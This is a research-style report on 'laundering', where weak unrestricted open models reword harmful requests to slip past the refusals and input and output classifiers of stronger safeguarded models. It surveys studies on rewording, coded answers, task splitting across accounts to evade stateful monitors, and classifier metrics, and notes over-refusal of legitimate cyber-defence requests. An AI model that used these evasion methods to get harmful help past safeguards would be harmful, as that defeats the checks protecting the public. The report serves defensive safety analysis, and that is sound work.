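# Weak unrestricted AI models as rewriting stages: how far rewording defeats the safeguards of stronger models

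## What a laundering stage is and how a safeguard's losses are measured

A laundering stage is a step in which an AI model without safeguards rewords harmful material before a stronger model with safeguards receives it. Both models are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies mostly run the strongest ones as services, keeping them on their own computers, training them to refuse harmful requests and adding filters around them. These are *safeguarded models*. An *unrestricted open model* is one that anyone can download and that refuses little or nothing, often because someone has removed its safety training.

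The unrestricted model is usually the weaker of the two, so a user with bad intentions would want both. It may be able to rephrase a question that it lacks the knowledge to answer. A safeguarded model is poorly suited to laundering because it tends to refuse the rephrasing too. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) needed reworded harmful requests for a measurement in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, and they note that a model with safety training "refuses or distorts exactly these inputs". An unrestricted model lacks the safety training that causes this. It also runs on the user's own machine, so the company behind the safeguarded model never receives the original wording to compare with the new one.

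Laundering changes the *surface form* of a text (its words, order, style and language). It must preserve the *semantic content* (what the text says or asks for), because a model cannot supply what the user wants if the rewritten request no longer expresses it. The damage to a safeguard therefore depends on how much the safeguard responds to form rather than content.

### One exchange, three checkpoints

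Suppose a film service runs a model that must not give away endings, and a user asks how a certain film ends. (The example is invented, and harmless on purpose.)

The request first goes to an *input classifier*, a separate model that scores the user's text before any answer is generated. If the score passes a set threshold, the exchange stops. "How does the film end?" scores high. "What has become of the captain by the time the credits roll?" asks for the same thing, but it may score low if the classifier has learned to associate forbidden requests with words like "end" and "ending". Rewording can change every word the classifier receives without changing the meaning, which the classifier has to infer from the words alone.

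If the request gets through, the safeguarded model has its own chance to refuse. It works from the same text, along with whatever came earlier in the conversation. The difference is that the model has to understand the request well enough to answer it, so a user who buries the meaning too deeply gets a useless reply. What rewording can do here is narrower: it can produce a request that the model understands but no longer treats as one to refuse. (Some companies also attach activation probes at this point, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text.)

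The last checkpoint is the *output classifier*, which screens the answer. "The captain drowns" gives away the ending however the user phrased the question. If the classifier receives only the answer, rewording the request can affect it only by changing the answer's wording.

This distinction is slightly less clear in real systems. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, point out that many pipelines give the classifier both the request and the answer but instruct it to judge only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead describes an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

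The failure rates of two checkpoints can be multiplied only if the checkpoints fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input classifier passes 40% of reworded requests and the model would answer 50% of the same requests. If the two fail independently, 20% get through both. If the model answers every request that the classifier passes, 40% get through, and the model's own refusals add no protection. The evidence points towards the second case. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave the same 647 harmful requests, each worded at three degrees of plainness, to a model and to the classifiers that might guard it, and found that the model and classifiers tend to miss the same ones.

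### Rewording, disguising and splitting

Three ways of getting past these checkpoints are easy to confuse, and studies often combine them.

*Rewording* changes how the user asks. To measure its effect, Zhou and colleagues hold the harmful intent fixed, vary only the surface form, and then check that the intent survived. The check is needed because a rewording can turn a dangerous question into a mild one, which the model does nothing wrong by answering. Karne guards against this by having graders compare each answer with the original request instead of the softened one. A study that skips such a step can overstate how much rewording achieves.

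*Disguising* changes how the model answers. In the film example, the user would ask for the answer in an agreed code, and the output classifier would receive a sentence that doesn't appear to reveal the ending. Cunningham and colleagues describe answers in which innocuous terms stand for sensitive ones. Some of these answers can't be interpreted without the request, which the output classifier doesn't see. A laundering stage that only rewords requests doesn't exploit this weakness, so results on disguised answers are weak evidence of what such a stage can do.

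*Splitting*, or decomposition, divides one request into several. A user might ask who appears in the film's last scene, and later, perhaps from another account, who survives the shipwreck. Each question is innocent on its own and disguises nothing in its wording, so a filter that checks one message at a time would find nothing wrong with either.

Cunningham and colleagues also report a case in which a harmful request is broken into fragments within a single prompt, which the model then reassembles. This resembles splitting, but differs in that a good enough filter could in principle reassemble the fragments as the model does, because it receives them all in one place.

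### Where unrestricted models come from

Companies and research groups publish the weights of their models (the numbers that a model consists of) for reasons unrelated to misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralised power and safety research among the benefits, and puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. Once the weights are public, others can use and modify the model without the developer's oversight (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that the safeguards of every one could be removed, a result the University of Waterloo reported in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The study covered models of up to 8 billion parameters before extending to sizes of 32 and 70 billion.

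Many people do remove these safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags advertising that their safeguards were gone, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports a broader search of the platform, which found 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these held original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, and the rest were merged models and datasets.

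Both counts are rough. 10a Labs sorted the repositories with a single pass by a language model, with no human check, and did not look at other platforms or private collections. Neither count measures how many people use the models or how many use them to reword text. But the models are clearly available, and producers are releasing more of them. They released about 89 original models a month up to late 2025 and about 338 a month after that. 41% of all entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. Taking models down has a limited effect because copies sit in many accounts. After the data collection, one account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

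The people who make these models mostly don't present them as tools for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safety training and calls that training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removal "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the supply "a natural magnet for the bad guys". 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on these models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The other three quarters could serve malicious or legitimate purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for attacks on computer systems, but a model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for that. The platform has taken down at least one model marketed for attacks and left others up.

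"Weak" is a relative term. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe an open-weight model that can build complete software exploits on its own and that its developer released "without meaningful safeguards". They write for Anthropic, which competes with that developer. Someone who has a model like that may not need a safeguarded one for the same job. Laundering matters where the safeguarded model is still more capable than the unrestricted one.

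### Measuring what a safeguard loses

A classifier gives each text a score, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which it flags a text. Measures of the classifier's quality are based on these scores and the threshold.

- The *detection rate* is the share of target items, here harmful requests or answers, that the classifier flags. Many papers call it recall.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
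- *AUROC* is the probability that the classifier gives a random target item a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. It needs no threshold.
- The *label flip rate* is the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the classifier's verdict.

Pinneri and Louizos illustrate a flip with two polite refusals. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which is unsafe under the usual cutoff of 0.5. The label flip rate measures this instability well, but it counts flips in both directions, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean that harmful text gets through. The rate also grows with the number of paraphrases tried. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict (an invented figure), ten paraphrases would flip about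 40% of texts. The real growth is slower because paraphrases of one text tend to succeed or fail together, but two label flip rates are still comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of attempts.

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises its detection rate but can also flag more harmless traffic, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold. A fair comparison of two wordings sets the threshold on harmless traffic first, then uses it for both.

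In an invented example, a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier runs at 1% FPR and detects 90% of harmful exchanges in their original wording. Laundering reduces detection to 60%, so the company lowers the threshold until detection is back at 90%. How much this raises the FPR depends on how the scores are distributed. If harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, the FPR rises to just under 10%, which the table rounds up.

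| | FPR | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmful exchanges missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Reworded, same threshold | 1% | 60 | 40 | 9,999 |
| Reworded, lower threshold | 10% | 90 | 10 | 99,990 |

Rewording raises the number of misses from 10 to 40 and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. Recovering the 30 lost detections adds 89,991 false alarms, or about 3,000 per detection. If staff spend a minute reviewing each flag, that adds about 1,500 hours of work. If the system instead blocks whatever it flags, one in ten harmless exchanges now fails. If a company reported only "90% detection" before and after, readers would not see the loss, because all of it is in the last column.

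AUROC also barely reflects this loss. Under the same bell curves, the fall in detection rate from 90% to 60% lowers AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.97, because AUROC averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% has only a hundredth of the weight. Karne's measurements show almost the same pattern in a real classifier. When the 647 requests went from plain to indirect wording, the AUROC of WildGuard, an openly available input classifier, fell from 0.99 to 0.96, while its detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 0.88 to 0.54.

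Allowing more false positives does not reliably recover the loss either. Karne allowed four text classifiers false positive rates of up to 10%, and they still passed more than a third of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

Companies use much stricter settings than these. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic during a month-long trial. That rate would produce 500 flags in the invented million, compared with about 10,000 at 1% FPR. Harmful exchanges exceed a strict threshold by a smaller margin, so rewording can more easily bring them below it. With the bell curves of the example, a classifier held to 0.1% FPR would detect about 70% of harmful exchanges in their original wording and about 30% after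 laundering.

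## Three views of what rewording can do to a safeguard

Detection rates can show that rewording makes a classifier less effective, but not why, or whether a better classifier would be less affected. The literature contains three views. On the *wording view*, safeguards learn how people usually phrase harmful requests, so new phrasing defeats them. On the *meaning view*, a reworded request must keep its harmful content to be useful to the sender, so a classifier that responds to content can still detect it. On the *limits view*, even that classifier would miss some harm, because it is usually weaker than the model it guards and because harm can come from a combination of messages that are each harmless alone.

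This report reconstructs the three views from the work of researchers who mostly weren't answering one another and don't use these labels. Several of them supply evidence for more than one view.

### The wording view

Developers test safeguards on collections of harmful requests that tend to be blatant. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined two of the most widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found them full of "triggering cues", overtly negative words and phrases that people with something to hide would rarely use. Many requests are also near-copies of one another, including over 45% of the 520 in AdvBench. After the researchers removed the cues, models that had refused nearly all of the requests answered most of them.

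*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) divides a prompt into its content, which determines whether the request is harmful, and its shortcut features, such as formatting and sensitive keywords, which only tend to accompany harmful requests in the training data. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and relying on simple features reduces them fastest. Once keywords alone give the right result on nearly every example, few errors remain from which the model could learn to recognise intent. Suppose every forbidden request in the film service's training data contains the word "ending" and no permitted request does. A classifier that only checks for that word makes no errors on this data, so further training has none to correct.

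Real training sets contain patterns of this kind. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited WildGuardMix, a public training set for classifiers, and found that it labels all 10,651 of its refusals to harmful requests as harmless. When the researchers added words of refusal to harmful answers and changed nothing else, a classifier trained on this set switched its verdict to harmless for 38% of them, compared with under 1% when they added unrelated sentences. Two classifiers trained on a more varied range of safe answers switched for about 5%, roughly as often as they did for unrelated sentences. The three classifiers differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the data caused the weakness.

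Karne provides better evidence of cause by retraining a single classifier on different data. After training on harmful requests at every level of directness, alongside ordinary harmless ones, the classifier flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, up from under 1%. It had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. When it was trained instead on a different mixture that included safe requests resembling harmful ones, it missed nearly all of the indirect harmful requests that the guarded model would answer. Karne's explanation is that the classifier uses any style of wording that appears under only one label as a shortcut to that label.

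The safeguarded model can often understand a wording that its safeguards don't cover. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this "mismatched generalization" and explains that models learn language from far larger and more varied data than they receive in safety training, so they can follow many phrasings that safety training didn't include. A rewriting stage would put a request into one of those phrasings.

The wording view is more defensible if it claims only that rewording works to the extent that it removes the particular cues a safeguard depends on. Taken literally, the view implies that almost any new phrasing should help the user, which Zhou and colleagues' results contradict. They compared four kinds of rewording with the original requests on five models. Only one of these 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant rise in harmful answers, while five showed a significant fall. Three of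 the four kinds relied on machine translation, which does not make a blunt request less blunt. Karne varied the bluntness itself and found large effects.

Indirect framing, the fourth kind in Zhou and colleagues' study, fits this version less well. It should have removed such cues, but it produced no significant rise either. This may be because it often changed what the request asked for. A language model judged the intent preserved in only 82% of indirect versions, compared with 92% to 94% for the other three kinds.

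### The meaning view

That loss of intent points to a constraint on every laundering stage, which one can set out as a dilemma:

1. The user wants a particular piece of harmful help, and the safeguarded model can respond only to what the request conveys.
2. The reworded request either conveys what the user wants or it doesn't.
3. If it does, the harmful content is present in the text, and a classifier that understands the text can detect it.
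4. If it doesn't, the model answers some other question, and the user gains little.
5. So rewording can't secure a useful answer without leaving something to detect.

Karne's results bear on step 3. The model refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request, so the content had clearly survived the rewording. The classifiers missed many of the softened requests. But after training on harmful and harmless text at every level of directness, one of them caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24%, so the text already contained the information needed to detect them.

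Step 4 has weaker support. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much less useful a model's answers become when a user gets past its refusals. Judging a dangerous answer takes rare expertise, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and checked whether the answers they obtained anyway were correct. The tax is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same model without the added refusals. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the tax is 25%. The measured tax reached 92% for some methods that rewrote the request heavily, while others barely reduced accuracy.

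Those were older models, and newer ones lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% for the least capable model they tested and 7.7% for the most capable, and they advise developers not to count on such losses when arguing that a model is safe. Most of the methods they tested relied on ciphers, so the averages are weak evidence about plain rewording. Still, a defender can't assume that a request that gets through will produce a poor answer. The dilemma depends mostly on step 3.

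The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that rewording removes only part of a request's meaning. A reworded request can still look suspicious and succeed, as long as it keeps enough meaning for the model to answer usefully and scores below the classifier's threshold. How much room there is to do both depends on the classifier and can't be determined from the argument alone.

The meaning view is more plausible for answers, because they have to contain what the user wants in a usable form. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters on answers may be easier to design because they have more information.

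The argument has two unstated premises. Step 3 assumes that the classifier understands as much as the model it guards, since otherwise the model could act on a meaning that the classifier misses. The argument as a whole also assumes that the harm is contained in one message, so that there is a single text to check.

### The limits view

On the limits view, neither premise is reliable. Companies normally use filters that are smaller and cheaper than the model. Ball and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A company with an equally capable filter could use that filter in place of the model, and the company would then have to ask whether the filter itself was trustworthy. *Jailbroken* concludes that safety mechanisms may have to be as sophisticated as the model, which it calls "safety-capability parity". Ball and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models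 no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in contrived ways.

How much this matters for laundering depends on what the rewriter produces. If a weak model rewrites a request in plain prose, a classifier of similar ability should usually follow the sentences, but it may lack the knowledge to see what they imply. Suppose the film service answers, "The film is faithful to the novel to the last page." Someone who has read the novel now knows the captain's fate, but a classifier with no knowledge of the novel can't tell how much the sentence gives away. Such cases are probably common in technical subjects, where a strong model also has the most to add.

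The second premise fails when a user splits a harmful task into harmless parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a user can build a forbidden output out of permitted ones if the user knows how the parts fit together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extend the argument to pairs of models. They observe that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A safeguarded model can do the difficult part without breaking any rule, and an unrestricted model can then do the easy part. In the film example, the service lets a user ask which characters return in the sequel. An unrestricted model then compares the answer with the original cast and works out who probably died.

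In one experiment, two models together produced working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The tasks were synthetic and another language model judged the results, so the exact rate matters less than the size of the increase. The researchers' broader point is that a model can contribute to harm even if it always refuses correctly.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) gives four conditions for such an attack: the service refuses the whole task, a filter that sees only one of the smaller requests should allow it, no single answer is enough to complete the task, and the combined answers are enough. When these conditions hold, a classifier could interpret every message correctly and still be right to allow each one.

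This argument counts against relying on single-message filters, however good they are. It doesn't show that rewording defeats them, because splitting a task changes what is requested in each message. It also applies only to tasks that can be split this way, and it doesn't establish how many can.

### Where the views part

The three views can all be partly true, and they would lead a company to spend its money differently. Five questions separate them.

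- *How much does wording alone matter?* If the wording view is right, removing overt cues should cause large losses even when the intent is intact. If the meaning view is right, those losses should shrink as training covers more ways of saying the same thing.

- *How capable must the rewriter be?* Swapping out trigger words takes little skill. Preserving a technical request while changing its wording takes more, because the rewriter has to know which details matter. Planning a split might seem harder still, but *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that a weaker open model, which solved none of a set of twelve tasks alone, reached a solve rate of 64% by delegating parts to a stronger model. The stronger model managed 44% by itself.

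- *Does the answer give the request away?* The meaning view depends heavily on a yes. Feng and colleagues show that classifiers can learn shortcuts about answers too. And some answers are hard to judge even with full attention to their content: Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

- *Is screening for meaning affordable?* A classifier as capable as the model would be expensive to run on every exchange. Anthropic puts the added computing cost of its second-generation classifiers at about 1%, because a cheap probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The saving creates a dependence on the probe, since the stronger classifier can't correct a miss that it never receives.

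- *Are single messages the right thing to judge?* *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes measuring how much harmful information a user gains over many answers, and limiting it by withholding some answers at random, with a probability that depends on how much they could leak. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole matter as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. A stateful monitor, which judges requests together with earlier ones, follows the same approach. It has to know which requests belong together, and a user who spreads them over several accounts can keep that from it.

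## How much input classifiers and refusals lose when a request is reworded

More studies have measured how rewording affects a model's refusals than how it affects input classifiers. Their results range from almost no change to nearly total failure. Much of this variation arises because the studies changed different things about the requests and defined success differently.

### Refusals across five wordings

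The most careful measurement of refusals found that rewording had a small average effect. Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. They prepared each request in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and a version that asks indirectly. They sent the same 1,850 texts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Each model answered each text once, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. They capped answers at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

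Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer made none of the five models, judged the answers. It saw the original harmful request alongside each answer and decided whether the answer was a refusal and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content. An answer to a softened request therefore counted as unsafe only if it helped with the original one. A human annotator labelled 185 of the answers without seeing Claude's verdicts. The two agreed closely on which answers were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and kappa stayed above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language text. GPT-4o relabelled 250 answers and agreed with Claude less closely, with a kappa of 0.67, but the two models found almost the same number of unsafe answers, 21 and 19.

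Rewording did not meaningfully increase the share of unsafe answers. Averaged over the five models, that share was 12.4% for the original wording and ranged from 7.9% to 12.5% across the other four forms.

Different requests succeed in different forms, which the average doesn't show. A model may refuse one request in English but answer it in Chinese, and do the reverse for another, so the two cancel out in the average. In the table, a request counts as unsafe if any of its five forms produced an unsafe answer. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless requests.

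| Model | Unsafe in the original form | Unsafe in the worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Harmless requests newly refused in some other form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

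Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests were safe in their original form but unsafe in another. A user with a laundering stage can try several wordings, so the fourth column reflects their chance of success better than the average does.

Five forms also give a model five chances to fail, so some of these new failures could be due to chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 phrased 98% of its repeat answers differently, but repetition didn't turn any of the 370 requests from safe to unsafe for either model. The new failures in these two models therefore came from the wording. The researchers didn't run this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase. Rewordings that changed the request don't explain much of the increase either. When the researchers excluded every rewording that Claude judged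 to have done so, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

On average, a single form of a request exposed 53% of the failures that all five forms exposed together, and three forms exposed 85%, so the gains from adding forms appear to level off. But three of the four rewordings used the same Chinese translation software, so the gains may shrink only because the forms resemble one another. The tests of individual forms could also easily have missed a moderate rise in failures, because in a typical comparison only 26 of the 370 requests changed outcome in either direction.

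The harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer program. Between 6% and 18% of them went from an answer to a refusal in at least one other form. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new unsafe answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewording may make models generally erratic rather than specifically less safe, although they caution that the harmless and harmful requests cover different topics. Erratic behavior is still a problem for a company defending a model, because a user who wants a harmful answer can discard the refusals and keep the one success, and people with ordinary questions get the extra refusals.

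Models' sensitivity to particular words already leads them to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

When Zhou and colleagues' study appeared in August 2026, none of the five models it tested was still among the strongest. Tests of later models suggest that the inconsistency has shrunk in some cases but not disappeared. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that Claude models behaved consistently across paraphrases 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 75% of the time. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8, in all five runs, refused one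 request for offensive material about an ethnic group but answered a related request with a list of slurs.

### Fewer refusals, fewer harmful answers

The indirect versions are the part of the study closest to an unrestricted rewriting stage, because DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, reworded harmful requests that the researchers then sent to other companies' models. The match isn't exact, since DeepSeek-V3 still had its safety training and the researchers used it through an online service instead of running it themselves.

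Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 61.6% of the indirect ones, but its unsafe answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.3%. The lower refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the rewording weakened the model's defences. The share of answers that neither refused nor gave usable harmful help rose from about 14% to about 31%, assuming no answer both refused and gave such help.

The obvious explanation for the fall of about 28 unsafe answers is the loss of intent mentioned earlier. It affected about 65 of the 370 indirect versions, so it could account for the whole fall. Zhou and colleagues note that some indirect versions had become abstract questions.

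Lost intent can't account for the results with the other forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro also refused less when it received Chinese (58.6%) or mixed-language requests (63.2%), and its unsafe answers again roughly halved, to 7.8% and 6.5%. Only about 22 of the mixed-language requests had lost their intent, but unsafe answers to that form fell by about 31. Even if all 22 had originally drawn unsafe answers, nine of the 31 would remain unexplained. The model may have answered more of these requests in safe, general terms, or the 256-token limit may have cut off answers before they reached the harmful part. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

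DeepSeek-V3 also received the indirect versions it had written itself. It refused them more often than the originals (85.7% versus 77.3%), and its unsafe answers fell from 18.9% to 6.8%. Evidently, a model that rewords a request won't necessarily answer it.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports another case in which rewording worked against the attacker. It took 1,440 prompts designed to get past a small open model's refusals and reworded them to look less like known attacks. About 16% of the reworded prompts got past a filter that compares prompts with a store of known attacks, but only 1.4% succeeded in the end, compared with 4.9% of the unaltered prompts. The paper suggests that the rewording may have weakened the features that made the attacks work. Plain harmful requests don't have these features, so the result applies only loosely to laundering.

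Refusal counts are therefore a poor measure of what a rewriting stage achieves. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, classed a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, then had a sample of the remaining replies audited. Of 135 audited replies to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers, or refusals in words the list didn't include.

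### Commercial classifiers in 2025

The best evidence on input classifiers that companies offer as services is nearly two years old. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested OpenAI's Moderation API, the Perspective API, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai's classifier. Websites use such services to screen what people post. OpenAI also requires customers to run its classifier over the data they want to train its models on.

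The tests used online comments, not requests to an AI model. The comments came from several sets in a public collection labelled for toxicity, plus 1,147 political comments from Reddit. Achara and Chhabra changed every comment in two ways. The lighter change translated one sentence into German and back, and the heavier one used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a safeguarded model, to paraphrase the text. They compared the share of comments that each classifier flagged before and after the changes.

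The translation changed this share by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the paraphrase by 5 to 32. On the paraphrased comments, the share changed most for OpenAI's classifier, by 20 to 32 points, and least for Clarifai's, by 5 to 13. These are net changes, in which a comment that becomes "safe" cancels one that becomes "unsafe", so the number of changed verdicts is higher. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged.

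The actual loss is smaller than 65%, because the wording of an insult is part of its harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned a remark that a man "looks like a slob" into one that he looks unkempt, and a classifier may be correct to pass the second version. Politely rewording a request for dangerous instructions, however, doesn't make the instructions less dangerous. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that 35 had become harmless after rewording, including 16 of the 100 from Reddit. Softened content therefore explains part of the change in verdicts, but probably not most of it.

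The study took OpenAI's verdicts as given and used a cutoff of 0.5 for the other three classifiers, without measuring how many harmless comments each setting flags. A lower cutoff might have restored the lost detections, but it is unknown how many more harmless comments it would have flagged.

The OpenAI model in this test, text-moderation-007, is no longer the company's main moderation model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) studied three commercial services, including its successor, omni-moderation-latest, which screens both text and images. The study altered only images and found all three services vulnerable to simple changes, so it provides little evidence about how the new model handles paraphrased text.

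### Input classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate

Karne comes closest to the fair comparison described earlier. Four openly available classifiers each used a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows how many of the 647 harmful requests the classifiers flagged at those thresholds, and how many the guarded model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, answered at least once in eight tries.

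| | Blunt wording | Plain wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% |
| Answered by the guarded model | 2% | 11% | 53% |

Most of the loss occurs between plain and indirect wording. The classifier least affected by rewording, gpt-oss-safeguard, is also by far the largest and reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict. That fits the idea that a more capable classifier depends less on wording, but one model isn't enough to establish it, especially when between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne therefore used the majority verdict from three runs.

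At Anthropic's stricter setting of 0.1%, WildGuard missed 298 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, up from 177 at 1%. Qwen3Guard missed all 344. Both are general-purpose classifiers, and one trained for a few dangerous subjects may miss fewer requests at this setting.

The choice of harmless traffic used to calibrate the classifiers matters almost as much. When Karne recalibrated them on a second collection of real conversations, again at a 1% false positive rate, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258. Adding a second classifier didn't help. When either of two classifiers could flag a request and their combined false positive rate was limited to 1%, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153.

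Only 14 of the original requests were already indirect, so Claude Opus 5, a safeguarded model, wrote almost all of the indirect versions. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that Claude refused to reword, most of them about biology. The results therefore leave out many of the requests that developers worry about most, which an unrestricted model would presumably have reworded.

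Mishra and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 15 open models, using 1,712 reworded harmful requests and 536 harmless ones. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. At that rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% of the harmful requests, while the models themselves refused 32%. Llama Guard 3 had separated harmful from harmless perfectly on ordinary test requests (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC was 0.811 on the reworded ones.

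The 4.5% is not comparable with Karne's 1%, because Mishra and colleagues chose harmless requests that look suspicious. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused one that asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. A classifier that flags 4.5% of such requests would probably flag a much smaller share of harmless everyday requests.

Detection rates on public prompts can also be inflated, even before any rewording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of harmful prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts were different requests, not rewordings of the old ones, so the gap may reflect the classifier having been trained on the public prompts as well as the effect of wording. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) used current general models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini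 3.1 Pro as moderators, without fixing the false positive rate. It reports that they missed 38.4% of harmful inputs as first written and 80.3% after twelve rounds of adaptive rewriting.

No published study appears to have tested an unrestricted model's rewording against a deployed input classifier at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). Karne fixed the FPR but used open classifiers and a safeguarded rewriter. Achara and Chhabra tested deployed classifiers but also used a safeguarded rewriter, and they didn't fix the FPR. Zhou and colleagues used an open-weight rewriter but tested no classifier. The outcome of the missing experiment isn't obvious. Companies may have better classifiers than the open ones, but they run them at stricter thresholds. A weak unrestricted rewriter would accept every request but might lose more of the meaning.

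### Why measured effects range from almost nothing to almost everything

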